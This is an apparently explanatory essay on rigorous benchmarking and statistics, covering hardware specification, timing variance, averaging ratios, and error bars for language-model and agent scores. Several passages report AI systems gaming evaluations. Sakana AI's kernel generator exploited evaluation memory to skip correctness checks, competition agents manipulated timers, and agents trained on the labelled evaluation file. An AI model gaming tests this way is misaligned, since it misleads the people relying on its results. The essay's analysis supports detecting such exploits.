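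An absolute figure such as "2.3 ms per request" describes the machine it was measured on, and readers can do very little with it when the paper doesn't name that machine. If each request occupies one processor core for 2.3 ms, a website with 1,000 requests per second needs at least 2.3 such cores, or 4.6 cores that are half as fast. Without the processor model, the website's owner cannot tell which number to plan for. The comparison with 2.9 ms is weaker still, because the authors copied that figure from another paper and don't name the machine used there either.

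A missing hardware detail can hide a fault in the experiment. Heiser describes a graph, based on one in a real publication, in which a database's throughput rises almost in proportion to the number of clients. The machine had 32 cores, and the graph stopped at about one client per core, a light load for a database. When someone independently measured the same system under heavier loads, it scaled very badly. A reader who did not know the number of cores could not have seen that the graph ended too early.

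A ratio can be unreliable even when both measurements come from the same machine, as the reversals in the compiler experiment show. It is more useful to ask whether the missing detail could plausibly change the result by as much as the claimed improvement than to ask whether the result is absolute or relative. By that test, an unstated prompt barely weakens a 30-point lead on GPQA-Diamond, but an unstated harness can make a 5-point lead on SWE-bench Verified impossible to interpret.

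### Hosted models and confidential machines

Authors cannot always give a full specification. A company that hosts a model may replace it or change its settings without telling users, and outsiders may then be unable to repeat the test. Authors can still report the provider's exact model identifier, the interface they used, and the first and last dates of testing. If the provider offers a fixed version, they can use it instead of a name that always points to the latest model. They can also save every answer so that others can at least check the scoring once the model is unavailable.

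Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They estimate that papers could report its three core items, which are the exact version, the level of capability the authors claim to be testing, and the reasoning mode, in about two sentences. Under the checklist's separate specification, however, journals should reject papers without the version and the test date, and the two documents have not been reconciled. For hosted models, there is a stronger case for requiring the date than the level of capability, because readers can often judge the intended level from the title and abstract but cannot work out when the test took place.

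Open-weight models are easier to keep fixed because authors can run their own copy. If they use an outside provider, they can first try to reproduce a known score. The developer's own service can act as a reference, although Epoch AI notes that it may offer weaker data security, which matters for private test questions.

A company that does not want to describe its servers can repeat the timing on a cloud machine that anyone can rent. It can also time a public benchmark program on its own servers so that readers can roughly compare their speed with that of other machines, though faster hardware seldom speeds up two programs equally. Users of a hosted model rarely know which machines ran it, but they can report the length of each request and answer, the time of day, the region and whether the timing includes the network.

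Even a full specification may not explain a result. Mytkowicz and colleagues suspected that some of their link-order effects came from a Core 2 feature that speeds up short loops, but they could not confirm this because Intel had not published a full description. Naming the processor still lets others test the same model.

### A minimum platform specification

Besides the processor, clock and memory, Heiser asks for the release of the operating system and of any hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several users. Compiler versions are often relevant, cache sizes matter for memory-heavy tests, and network speeds matter for tests that use a network. For row A, four lines would cover the essentials. The details below are as invented as the filter:

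- Machine: AMD EPYC 9354 processor, 1 of 32 cores used, clock fixed at 3.25 GHz; 128 GB of memory; no accelerator; no other users.
- Software: Ubuntu 24.04 with Linux 6.8 and default security patches; PyTorch 2.5.1; filter version 1.2, compiled with gcc 13.2 at O2, logging off.
- Work: requests of 1 to 4 kilobytes, one at a time; timing starts when the full request arrives and ends with the decision to block or allow it.
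- Baseline: earlier system, version 3.0 with default settings, timed on the same machine with the same requests.

A language-model score needs different details. The list below draws on VERSIO-AI and adds the token limit and the treatment of failed requests, both of which affected scores in Epoch AI's provider tests:

- Model: exact identifier, provider, interface and dates of testing; for a downloaded model, also the file version and any compression.
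- Settings: reasoning effort, temperature, token limit and tools, with "provider's default" written out where the authors changed nothing.
- Test: benchmark version, number of questions, full prompt, and name and version of the harness.
- Scoring: number of runs, method of grading, and treatment of failed requests and cut-off answers.

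## Timings taken from a single run

If the 2.3 ms in row A came from a single run, readers cannot tell whether variation between runs on the same machine could account for the filter's 0.6 ms lead over the earlier system. They could not work out that variation even from a complete platform specification.

### Inside one timing

A test program times a request by reading the clock just before sending the request to the filter and again when the decision comes back. The clock advances in steps, and reading it takes a little time. With a 1 ms step, a 2.3 ms request would be recorded as 2 or 3 ms. Authors can avoid this by timing 1,000 requests together and dividing by 1,000, but they then lose the individual times.

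A test program can also slow down the thing it measures. Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2016) note in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* that a call to the operating system, such as one to write out a result, can clear up to two thirds of a processor's fastest cache. So they kept all their timings in memory until each test had finished.

The first requests are usually slow because the cache does not yet hold the filter's data. Programs in languages such as Java also have to warm up. They run on a virtual machine, software that at first interprets the program step by step. As the program runs, a just-in-time compiler translates the most heavily used parts into faster machine code. Researchers usually discard the first few repetitions, often about five, and assume that the program has reached full speed by then.

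The same program can take a different amount of time on each run. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout explain two causes in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (2007). A virtual machine may choose which parts of a program to compile by checking at intervals what the program is doing, so two runs can produce different machine code. The operating system may also schedule the program's threads differently, which changes when the virtual machine pauses to free unused memory. They timed Java programs from two standard suites on an otherwise idle computer. The standard deviation was around 2% of the mean for most programs, but the slowest time was generally about 8% above the fastest for newly started programs and about 20% above for warmed-up ones.

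Background software and heat also affect timings. Barrett and colleagues found that a Linux profiling tool could interrupt each processor core up to 100,000 times a second. They also rejected one test machine because it occasionally overheated, which they knew only from a line in the system log.

Memory layout may matter less than the compiler experiment by Mytkowicz and colleagues suggests. *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time* (Kalibera and Jones, 2013) found the same link-order effect with the benchmark suite's small "training" inputs, which Mytkowicz and colleagues had also used. With full-size inputs, times varied by no more than 1.7% across 30 shuffled layouts, though two of the 12 programs still ran consistently slower with shuffled layouts, by 3.3% and 6.8%.

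Timing work on a graphics processor raises a different problem, because the main processor hands over the work and continues without waiting for the result. If the test program reads the clock at that point, it times only the handover. If the handover takes 0.01 ms and the computation takes 2 ms, every run will make the program appear 200 times faster than it is. The test program has to wait for the graphics processor to finish before reading the clock again. Timings of a language model also depend on the length of its output, since a longer answer takes longer even when the model produces each word at the same speed.

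### A thousand repetitions can still be one run

Authors can repeat a timing at several levels. They can send the same requests again to a running filter, restart it, rebuild it from source, or move to another machine. *µOpTime*, a 2025 paper on shortening suites of small speed tests, describes repetition at different levels as current standard practice.

The choice of level matters because some conditions change only when the program starts. The memory addresses of its data and much of its compiled code may stay fixed while it runs. Repeating requests within the same process then cannot show how the timings would differ with other addresses or compiled code.

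Suppose the filter's average time per request varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 ms between passes through the test requests, and its underlying speed varies between fresh starts with a standard deviation of 0.2 ms. After 1,000 passes in one process, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of ±1.96 × 0.3 / √1,000, or about ±0.02 ms. But all 1,000 passes share one start, which could have been 0.4 ms faster or slower than the average start. The published interval would therefore be about 20 times too narrow.

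Kalibera and Jones started several Java programs 30 times each, with 40 passes per start, and found that some varied more between starts and others varied more within a start. Times for lusearch9, a text-search program, varied by 3% within a start and 30% between starts, while times for bloat6 varied by 14% within a start and 4% between starts. Kalibera and Jones conclude that researchers must at least repeat the highest level at which random variation arises, and that repeating lower levels only saves time.

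For services spread over many servers, the machine is one of these levels. Bakshy and Frachtenberg, then at Facebook, wrote in *Design and Analysis of Benchmarking Experiments for Distributed Internet Services* that there was little research on how to measure such systems precisely without collecting a lot of data. Cloud machines of the same advertised type can differ, so a test on one of them is a sample of one machine, however many runs it includes. Such a test is enough to compare two filters on that machine, but a claim about how fast the filter runs on that type of machine requires tests on several.

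### Two possible outcomes for row A

Running both systems five times on one machine could test row A's lead. The runs should alternate between the two systems, so that a machine that gradually heats up slows both. The table below reuses the filter's five invented times and adds two invented sets of times for the earlier system.

| System | Five runs (ms) | Mean | Standard deviation | Filter's lead, 95% interval |
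|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2.0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.26 | – |
| Earlier system, steady | 2.7, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.16 | 0.27 to 0.93 ms |
| Earlier system, erratic | 2.2, 2.3, 2.6, 3.1, 4.3 | 2.9 | 0.86 | −0.43 to 1.63 ms |

The standard error of a difference between two means is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is each system's standard deviation and n is its number of runs. If the earlier system's timings vary little, the standard error is 0.14 ms. Multiplying this by the critical t value of 2.36 gives a margin of error of 0.33 ms, which is smaller than the 0.6 ms lead.

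If the earlier system is erratic, the standard error is 0.40 ms and the lead is 0.6 ± 1.03 ms. This interval is rough, because five such uneven times give a poor estimate of the true variation. It includes both zero and leads of more than 1 ms, so the authors could not claim either that their filter is faster or that the two are equally fast.

If each system had been run only once, readers could not tell these situations apart. In the erratic case, a filter run can be paired with a run of the earlier system in 25 ways. The filter is ahead in 18 of these pairs, behind in five and tied in two, so authors who took a single pair would probably have reported a win.

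### Choosing the number of runs

Kalibera and Jones's procedure begins with a pilot experiment. They suggest about 20 repetitions at each level, or 30 if possible, with as few as 10 at the lower levels if time is short.

Suppose the filter in row A is started 20 times and makes 20 passes through 1,000 requests after each start. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) between passes within a start is 0.09, and the variance of the 20 start averages is 0.0445. Some of the variance in the start averages comes from the passes, because each average covers only 20 of them. Subtracting that part, 0.09 / 20, leaves 0.04 for the starts themselves. The standard deviations are therefore 0.3 ms for passes and 0.2 ms for starts, as used above.

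They also record what each repetition costs. Say a pass takes 2.3 seconds, and starting and warming up the filter takes 60. The most efficient number of passes per start is then

√[(cost of a start / cost of a pass) × (variance within a start / variance between starts)]

which is √[(60 / 2.3) × (0.09 / 0.04)], or 7.7, rounded up to 8. Expensive starts push the number up, and large differences between starts push it down. For lusearch9, the same formula gave Kalibera and Jones one pass per start. For xalan9, whose starts took over a minute and differed little, it gave 15.

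The number of starts depends on the precision needed. With eight passes per start, the variance of a start's average is 0.04 + 0.09 / 8, or about 0.051. An interval of ±0.1 ms then requires 1.96² × 0.051 / 0.1², or about 20 starts. Using Student's t raises this to 23, which takes half an hour of machine time. If the earlier system varies about as much and is measured the same way, the interval for the difference is √2 times wider, or ±0.14 ms. Authors who only want to defend a 0.6 ms lead could accept a wider interval and use far fewer starts.

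Programs differ widely in how many times they must be started to get a precise timing. Kalibera and Jones estimated that, on one of their machines, measuring a program called pmd9 to within 1% would take five starts, while measuring lusearch9 to within 5% would take 139. A fixed rule such as "we ran everything ten times" would therefore start pmd9 more often than necessary and lusearch9 far too few times.

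Georges and colleagues used a program that restarts the test until the confidence interval is within a set percentage of the mean, such as 1% or 2%, or until it reaches a limit, such as 30 starts. This rule can stop too early if the first few timings happen to agree. Kalibera and Jones would take at least five starts, because fewer give a poor estimate of the variance.

### One run on a quiet machine

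Repeated timing is nearly unnecessary for some programs on a dedicated machine with nothing else running. Kalibera and Jones timed the 12 programs in a standard suite for C compilers 30 times each on a desktop-class processor. None needed a warm-up, and five were so stable that fewer than five runs would have measured them to within 0.5%. They concluded that each build needed only one execution instead of the customary three, which saved about seven hours. They still recommended at least five builds, each with its own memory layout and its own execution.

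Barrett and colleagues went much further to reduce interference on their machines. They rebooted before every start, waited for the temperature to return to within 3°C of its original level, turned off the network and fixed the processor's clock rate. They then ran six small, well-known programs on a range of virtual machines, with 30 fresh starts and 2,000 repetitions per start. The programs took the same path through their code every time, so they should have warmed up and then run at a steady top speed.

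Depending on the computer, only 30.0% to 43.5% of the combinations of program and virtual machine settled at peak speed in all 30 starts. In a further 43.5% to 70.0%, the starts behaved differently from one another, and at least one slowed down over time or never settled. Memory clean-up and just-in-time compilation explained only some of this. The test counted lasting shifts of little more than a millisecond, so the percentages measure how often speed failed to settle, not how much time users would lose. A quiet machine removes only outside disturbances, and much of the variation arises in the software itself.

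A single run can be enough if earlier runs have shown that the program's running time hardly varies on that machine. Heiser accepts a statement such as "all standard deviations were below 1%" when the claimed effect is around 10%. The 21% lead in row A would be safe by that standard, but the authors would have to repeat the experiment before they could make such a statement.

### The fastest run, the median and the 99th percentile

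Most disturbances add time, so the fastest run is the closest to what the program would do undisturbed. It helps a developer check whether a change to the code removed work. It is of little use to website owners, who cannot choose to have only the best conditions. The fastest time also tends to fall as authors add runs, so the best of 30 has an advantage over the best of five.

Georges and colleagues tested how often the choice of summary changes a conclusion. They compared five garbage collectors, the components that free unused memory in a Java virtual machine, on 14 programs, three computers and 21 memory sizes. For each pair of collectors, they checked simple summaries, such as the best of three runs, against confidence intervals from 30 fresh starts. In up to 16% of comparisons of start-up speed, one collector looked faster in the simple summary although the confidence intervals overlapped.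 With some summaries, the wrong collector looked faster in more than 3% of cases. The mean and median were consistently more reliable than the best run, and they seemed to improve with more runs, whereas the best run did not.

The garbage collector SemiSpace looked clearly faster than GenCopy when each was judged by the best of 30 runs, although their averages were very close. At least one of SemiSpace's runs had been exceptionally fast. The choice of method mattered at the time because, of the 50 Java papers that Georges and colleagues surveyed, 10 reported the best run and 8 the average. They add that a large difference in speed would most likely show up under any of these methods.

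The median request time measures how long a typical request takes, and a few very slow requests barely affect it. An owner worried about slow requests needs the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of requests do not exceed. If a web page sends 50 requests through the filter and slow requests occur independently, the chance that at least one is among the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A filter with a median of 2 ms and a 99th percentile of 80 ms would therefore delay many visitors.

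Authors cannot calculate the 99th percentile of request times from the averages of five runs. They need many individual request times, because only ten in every thousand lie above that percentile. Those ten may all come from one pause in one process, so authors also need to collect times from several runs, restarting the process before each.

### Sakana AI's generated code

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented a system that uses language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark of operations written in the AI library PyTorch. The generated code was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250, but the paper reported speed-ups of more than 50x for a few operations.

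The report was dated 20 February. By 24 February, outsiders had failed to verify the speed-ups, and Sakana AI had admitted in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the statement. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

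*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, describes how such an exploit works. The test first runs the original PyTorch operation, which leaves the correct answer in memory, and then runs the generated kernel, which does nothing. If the test reads the kernel's output from the same part of memory, it gets the correct answer and passes the kernel. The measured time is very short because the kernel has done no work, and more runs would have given similarly short times.

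The system's search method made such errors more likely to reach the results. It produced more than 30,000 kernels and built new attempts from the faster ones, so any flaw that shortened a kernel's measured time gave it an advantage. Even with a sound test, the fastest of many candidates often had a lucky timing, so researchers need to time it again in fresh runs. The exploit does not discredit all 186 results, and a few false ones would barely change the median. The largest speed-ups are much more doubtful because each depends on a single kernel.

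Sakana AI's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues write that existing kernel benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their test conditions. They still report kernels that outperform PyTorch in practical applications.

The Stanford lab resized the simpler timed tasks to take between 1 and 15 ms. Dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, so launching a kernel could take far longer than running it. One resized task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. The lab also warns against timing one queue of work on the graphics processor while the kernel runs in another, which produces the same false speed as failing to wait for the kernel to finish.

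It also recommends comparing each time with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. In the 16-bit number format the lab uses as its example, an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 ms. Without running anything, a reader can tell that a reported time of 0.05 ms must be wrong.

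Cheating has continued in public competitions for kernel code, where entrants can read the test program. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found entries that got past the checks by manipulating the timer or recording physically impossible scores. They built more checks and deployed them in live competitions. The Stanford lab reports that new exploits appear whenever it blocks the known ones, and it advises people to read any generated code that scores unusually well, even if it has passed every automatic check.

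## Averages and AI scores reported without spread

Suppose two AI agents search the same program for planted bugs, and each makes five runs. The agents and their results are invented.

| Agent | Share of bugs found in each run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70%, 71%, 72%, 73%, 74% | 72% | 1.6 points |
| Erratic | 52%, 64%, 76%, 82%, 86% | 72% | 13.9 points |

A paper could correctly report a mean of 72% for both a steady agent and an erratic one. That mean may be all a company needs if it runs its agent every night, because good and bad nights even out. But a company that runs the agent only once, before a release, can expect about 70% from the steady agent and may get barely half from the erratic one.

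Real agents also differ in how much their scores vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, compared three runs per agent. The Opus and Qwen agents had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen's scores varied too much to rely on it reaching 0.80 again. Consistency alone doesn't make an agent good, since the Doubao agent scored 0.10 in all three runs.

### What "±" can mean

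A paper could correctly report the steady agent's score as "72 ± 1.6" (standard deviation), "72 ± 0.7" (standard error) or "72 ± 2.0" (95% confidence interval).

A reader who mistakes standard deviations for confidence intervals can reject a real improvement. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open-weight models on mathematics problems and reported standard deviations across runs with different seeds. The seeds controlled how each model generated its answers, not how it had been trained. On AIME'24, a competition with 30 questions, a small DeepSeek model scored 28.7 ± 4.8 over ten runs, and DeepScaleR, a version of it with further training, scored 37.0 ± 6.6. The two ranges overlap, but the 8.3-point difference between the averages is more than three times its standard error, which is √(4.8²/10 + 6.6²/10),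 or 2.6 points.

The reader also needs to know what varied between runs. These ten runs all used the same 30 questions, so the "±" doesn't measure how much either model's score would change with different questions. The following year's competition provides separate evidence: DeepScaleR led there too, by 30.3% to 22.3%.

Under the NeurIPS checklist, as reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, authors should also explain how they calculated their error bars and avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. One weak model in the table by Hochlehnert and colleagues scored 0.3 ± 1.1 on AIME'24. The 1.1 is a legitimate standard deviation, but a range of 0.3 ± 1.1 would include negative scores.

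### Averages of ratios

When authors average ratios of running times, the result can depend on which system they choose as the reference.

Suppose computer A takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 seconds on another, while computer B takes 10 and 100. Dividing B's times by A's gives ratios of 10 and 0.1, whose arithmetic mean is 5.05, so B looks about five times slower. Dividing A's times by B's gives 0.1 and 10, which have the same mean, so A looks about five times slower. A textbook supplement, *Choosing the Right Mean*, warns against taking the arithmetic mean of ratios, using an example with the same contradictory result.

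The geometric mean of the ratios is √(10 × 0.1), or 1, whichever computer is the reference. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended it for such normalized results. It is still popular when there is no obvious reference. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), which compares the speed of different correct fixes for the same software bug, uses it because none of the fixes is special.

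The arithmetic and geometric means are close when all the ratios are similar. Slowdowns of 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15 have means of 1.080 and 1.079. For slowdowns of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 20, the means are 5.8 and 2.3. In the most extreme of the security papers that van der Kouwe and colleagues recalculated, the arithmetic mean was also more than double the geometric mean. They calculated both means from the same published figures, so errors in reading numbers off a graph could not explain the gap. The gap was generally widest in papers that reported large overheads.

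However, the geometric mean rates computers A and B as equal, although A needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and B needs 110. Eeckhout, one of the researchers behind the Java timing study, later argued against the geometric mean in *R.I.P. geomean speedup*, which *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) cites. He proposes the harmonic mean of the speed-ups instead, assuming that the programs do equal work or take equal time.

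Suppose two programs take equal time on an old system, 10 seconds each, and a new system runs the first in 1 second and the second in 10. The speed-ups are 10 and 1. Their harmonic mean is the number of programs divided by the sum of the reciprocals, 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. This matches the overall speed-up a user would experience, since the total time falls from 20 seconds to 11. The geometric mean is 3.2, which does not correspond to any such total.

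This argument partly justifies using the arithmetic mean of slowdowns. A slowdown is the reciprocal of a speed-up, so averaging slowdowns arithmetically against one fixed baseline is the same calculation inverted. Someone who used to spend equal time in each of the four programs above would now wait 5.8 times as long overall, not 2.3 times. The worst case that van der Kouwe and colleagues counted as an error may therefore be a sound answer to a question that the paper never stated. Comparing that figure with another paper's geometric mean would still be a mistake.

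The choice of average can also change which agent ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much AI agents can speed up existing programs, Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean, 2.13×. GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score, which ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean when failed attempts count as no speed-up. Authors can avoid most of this dispute by publishing the individual times, so that readers can calculate whichever average fits their use.

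### Three sources of variation in an AI score

An AI score is usually a plain average of right and wrong answers, so the choice of mean is rarely a problem. The score can still vary for three reasons:

- Another set of test questions might have been easier or harder.
- The same model might answer the same question differently next time.
- The developer would have obtained a somewhat different model by training it again with another seed.

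Miller's error-bar method covers the first two. It splits the variance of a score into the variance between questions and the average variance among answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, and measures noise levels across more than 100,000 pairs of models. If a model answers each question once, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) includes both.

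Row D of the invented table reports 97.43% on 500 cases, "surpassing" a published 96.8%. No number of right answers out of 500 gives 97.43%, but if the figure is taken at face value, its standard error is √(0.9743 × 0.0257 / 500), or about 0.7 points. If the earlier system was also tested on 500 cases, its standard error is about 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.7² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 points, and the 95% interval for the filter's 0.63-point lead runs from about −1.4 to 2.7 points.

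The filter made about 13 mistakes and the earlier system 16. By Miller's sample-size formula, such a comparison would need about 11,000 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.63 points.

Even these standard errors are too small if the cases come in related groups. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and one that accounts for the groups gave 1.34. The 500 cases in row D would have the same problem if many of them were small variations on one attack.

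### Comparing answers case by case

The 1.1-point error assumes that the two systems were tested on independent sets of cases. If both answered the same 500 cases, researchers can compare them case by case. Cases that both got right or both got wrong then cancel out of the difference. This comparison also removes much of the chance variation in how hard the cases were.

Suppose both systems fail on the same 10 cases, the filter alone fails on 3 more, and the earlier system alone fails on 6. The filter leads by 3 cases, or 0.6 points. The standard error of this lead is √((9/500 − d²)/500), where d is the lead as a proportion and 9 is the number of cases on which only one system failed. This comes to 0.6 points, a little over half the unpaired standard error.

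Even so, pairing cannot make the difference in row D convincing. The evidence for the filter would be strongest if the earlier system failed on the same 13 cases as the filter, plus 3 more. If the systems were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same system one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all land on the same side.

Pairing helps more when a test is larger or each system answers every question several times. Wang estimates the effect of pairing on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using models that solve about half of them. In an unpaired comparison, one model must lead by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

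A paired comparison requires the earlier system's individual answers, which authors don't have if they copied its score from a paper. For readers who also lack those answers, Wang suggests using the standard error of a single model's score, which was close to the paired error of a difference on most of the benchmarks in the study. For row D, that would be about 0.7 points, so a convincing lead would have to be about twice that, or 1.4 points. This rule of thumb comes from language models that tend to do poorly on the same questions, so it may not suit two filters that work in very different ways.

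### More runs on the same questions

Authors often respond to doubts about a score by running the test again, but this reduces only the variation in the answers. Wang imagines two models taking the same 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each model always answers a given question the same way, so a thousand more runs would produce the same scores. But a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because a score of about 50 has a standard error of 5.

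The AIME'24 result allows a rough estimate of the error from variation between runs and from the choice of questions. For a score of 28.7% on 30 questions, the usual formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 4.8 points of variation between runs. Variances add, so the choice of questions accounts for √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the variation between runs to 1.5 points but doesn't change the error from the choice of questions, so the total is still 6.9 points.

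Ten runs on 30 questions do not count as 300 questions. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way, and Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on repeated runs alone. Error from the choice of questions is irrelevant only if readers care only about those particular questions, such as the published questions of a driving test.

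Repeated runs are still useful on small tests. Across 20 seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23. One question is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23, which has 40 questions. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. With that many seeds, several published gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, were no longer distinguishable from chance. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no significant improvement over the model they started from. DeepScaleR's gain held up, as did most gains from training on worked solutions.

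Miller calculates how much repeating each question helps on a 198-question test, under plausible assumptions about how two models' scores vary. With one answer per question, the smallest difference between the models that the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce this to about 7.5 points, but no amount of repetition would reduce it below about 6.6.

### AI agents

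An agent takes many steps, so a small early difference can change the rest of its run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst run of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One combination scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a paper could present its best run as a 5-point improvement over its worst.

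Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the researchers scored the result on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two models 52 times. With so many test flights, question error was only about 0.0005, but the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107. The best and worst pairings' averages differed by less than that, 0.0095.

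A comparison based on three runs of each pairing would have ranked the weaker pairing higher 28% to 44% of the time. A reliable ranking would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing, depending on the agents.

The best run was an especially poor guide. In 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. Excluding these 10 runs lowers the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A paper that reported only each agent's best run would have ranked a rule-breaking run first.

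### Temperature zero

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, summarizes tests at temperature zero as showing that a model's accuracy still varies by a few points. At this setting, the model should always choose its most likely next word, so its answers should not vary. Atil and colleagues ran one such test in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), using eight tasks from two multiple-choice collections.

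One cause is rounding. A computer rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the hardware and on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change is enough to reverse which one ranks higher.

*M-GATE* nevertheless relies on one run at temperature zero, on the grounds that the remaining variation is much smaller and affects only near-ties. That may be reasonable for its short tasks, but in the agent experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs of model and harness. On one task, two runs at temperature zero produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. Then one agent searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the second agent fixed the bug.

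Setting the temperature to zero can also change the performance that researchers wanted to measure. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Miller illustrates a subtler objection with a true-or-false test. Suppose that at normal temperature, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between answers to the same question, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question is either always right or always wrong. The total is still 1/4, but it is all between questions, so repeated runs cannot reduce it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and between answers to the same question at 0.8, while the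 total stayed about the same.

### Training the model again

None of these error bars includes the variation caused by changing the training seed. As Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recount, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one language model 2,100 times in 2020, changing only the seed, and the results differed substantially. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would explain on one benchmark, and fewer did on another. A standard error based on test questions can therefore be too small for a claim about a training method, although it is adequate for a claim about one finished model.

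Researchers with small models can use cross-validation to reduce the noise from both training and the choice of test cases. They split their data at random into a training part and a test part, train and score a model, then repeat with new splits and average the scores. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) measured how much this helps. On medical images and customer reviews, 20 splits reduced the noise from the choice of test cases as much as using a test set up to about 11 times larger would. In simulations, 200 splits were equivalent to a test set about 5 times larger for a simple, stable method and 15 times larger for one whose results depended more on its training data.

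Many researchers instead retrain several times on one fixed split. This averages out mistakes that vary between training runs, but it tests every model on the same cases. If the method involves no randomness, retraining on a fixed split adds no information.

Repeated splits also reveal occasional failures. When Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews, XLM-RoBERTa won most single comparisons but sometimes failed badly, so BERT had a slightly higher average. BERT ranked first in 24% of trials that used a single split and 56% of trials that averaged over 20 splits. Someone who can train several models and keep the best might still prefer XLM-RoBERTa, so authors need to say what they mean by "better".

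More splits eventually stop helping, because they reuse the same data. Eve and colleagues suggest checking after three splits whether the trained models make the same errors on the cases their test sets share. If so, further splits will add little. A significance test based on one set of splits also often missed real differences, however many splits the set included.

### The cost objection

Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups with little computing power. Smaller differences between agents take more runs to detect. To detect a difference d 80% of the time, each agent needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each agent, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 5-point gain takes 2. These numbers apply only to the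 same 500 tasks, because the formula leaves out the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

Some repeated tests are also cheap. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that, at list prices, one run of their flight task cost $0.08 with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code on the same model. Even 113 runs would cost only about $9 with pi and $210 with Claude Code.

A second training run of a large language model is harder to do, but developers can at least follow Türkoğlu's suggestion and state that there was only one. The standard error from the choice of questions can be calculated from the score and the number of questions, without another run. For row D, one line would be enough: "97.4% of 500 cases; standard error 0.7 points; one trained model, one attempt per case." If the authors also released the filter's 500 individual answers, a later team could make a paired comparison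 without running the filter again.

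## Detection rates, blocked attacks and other security results

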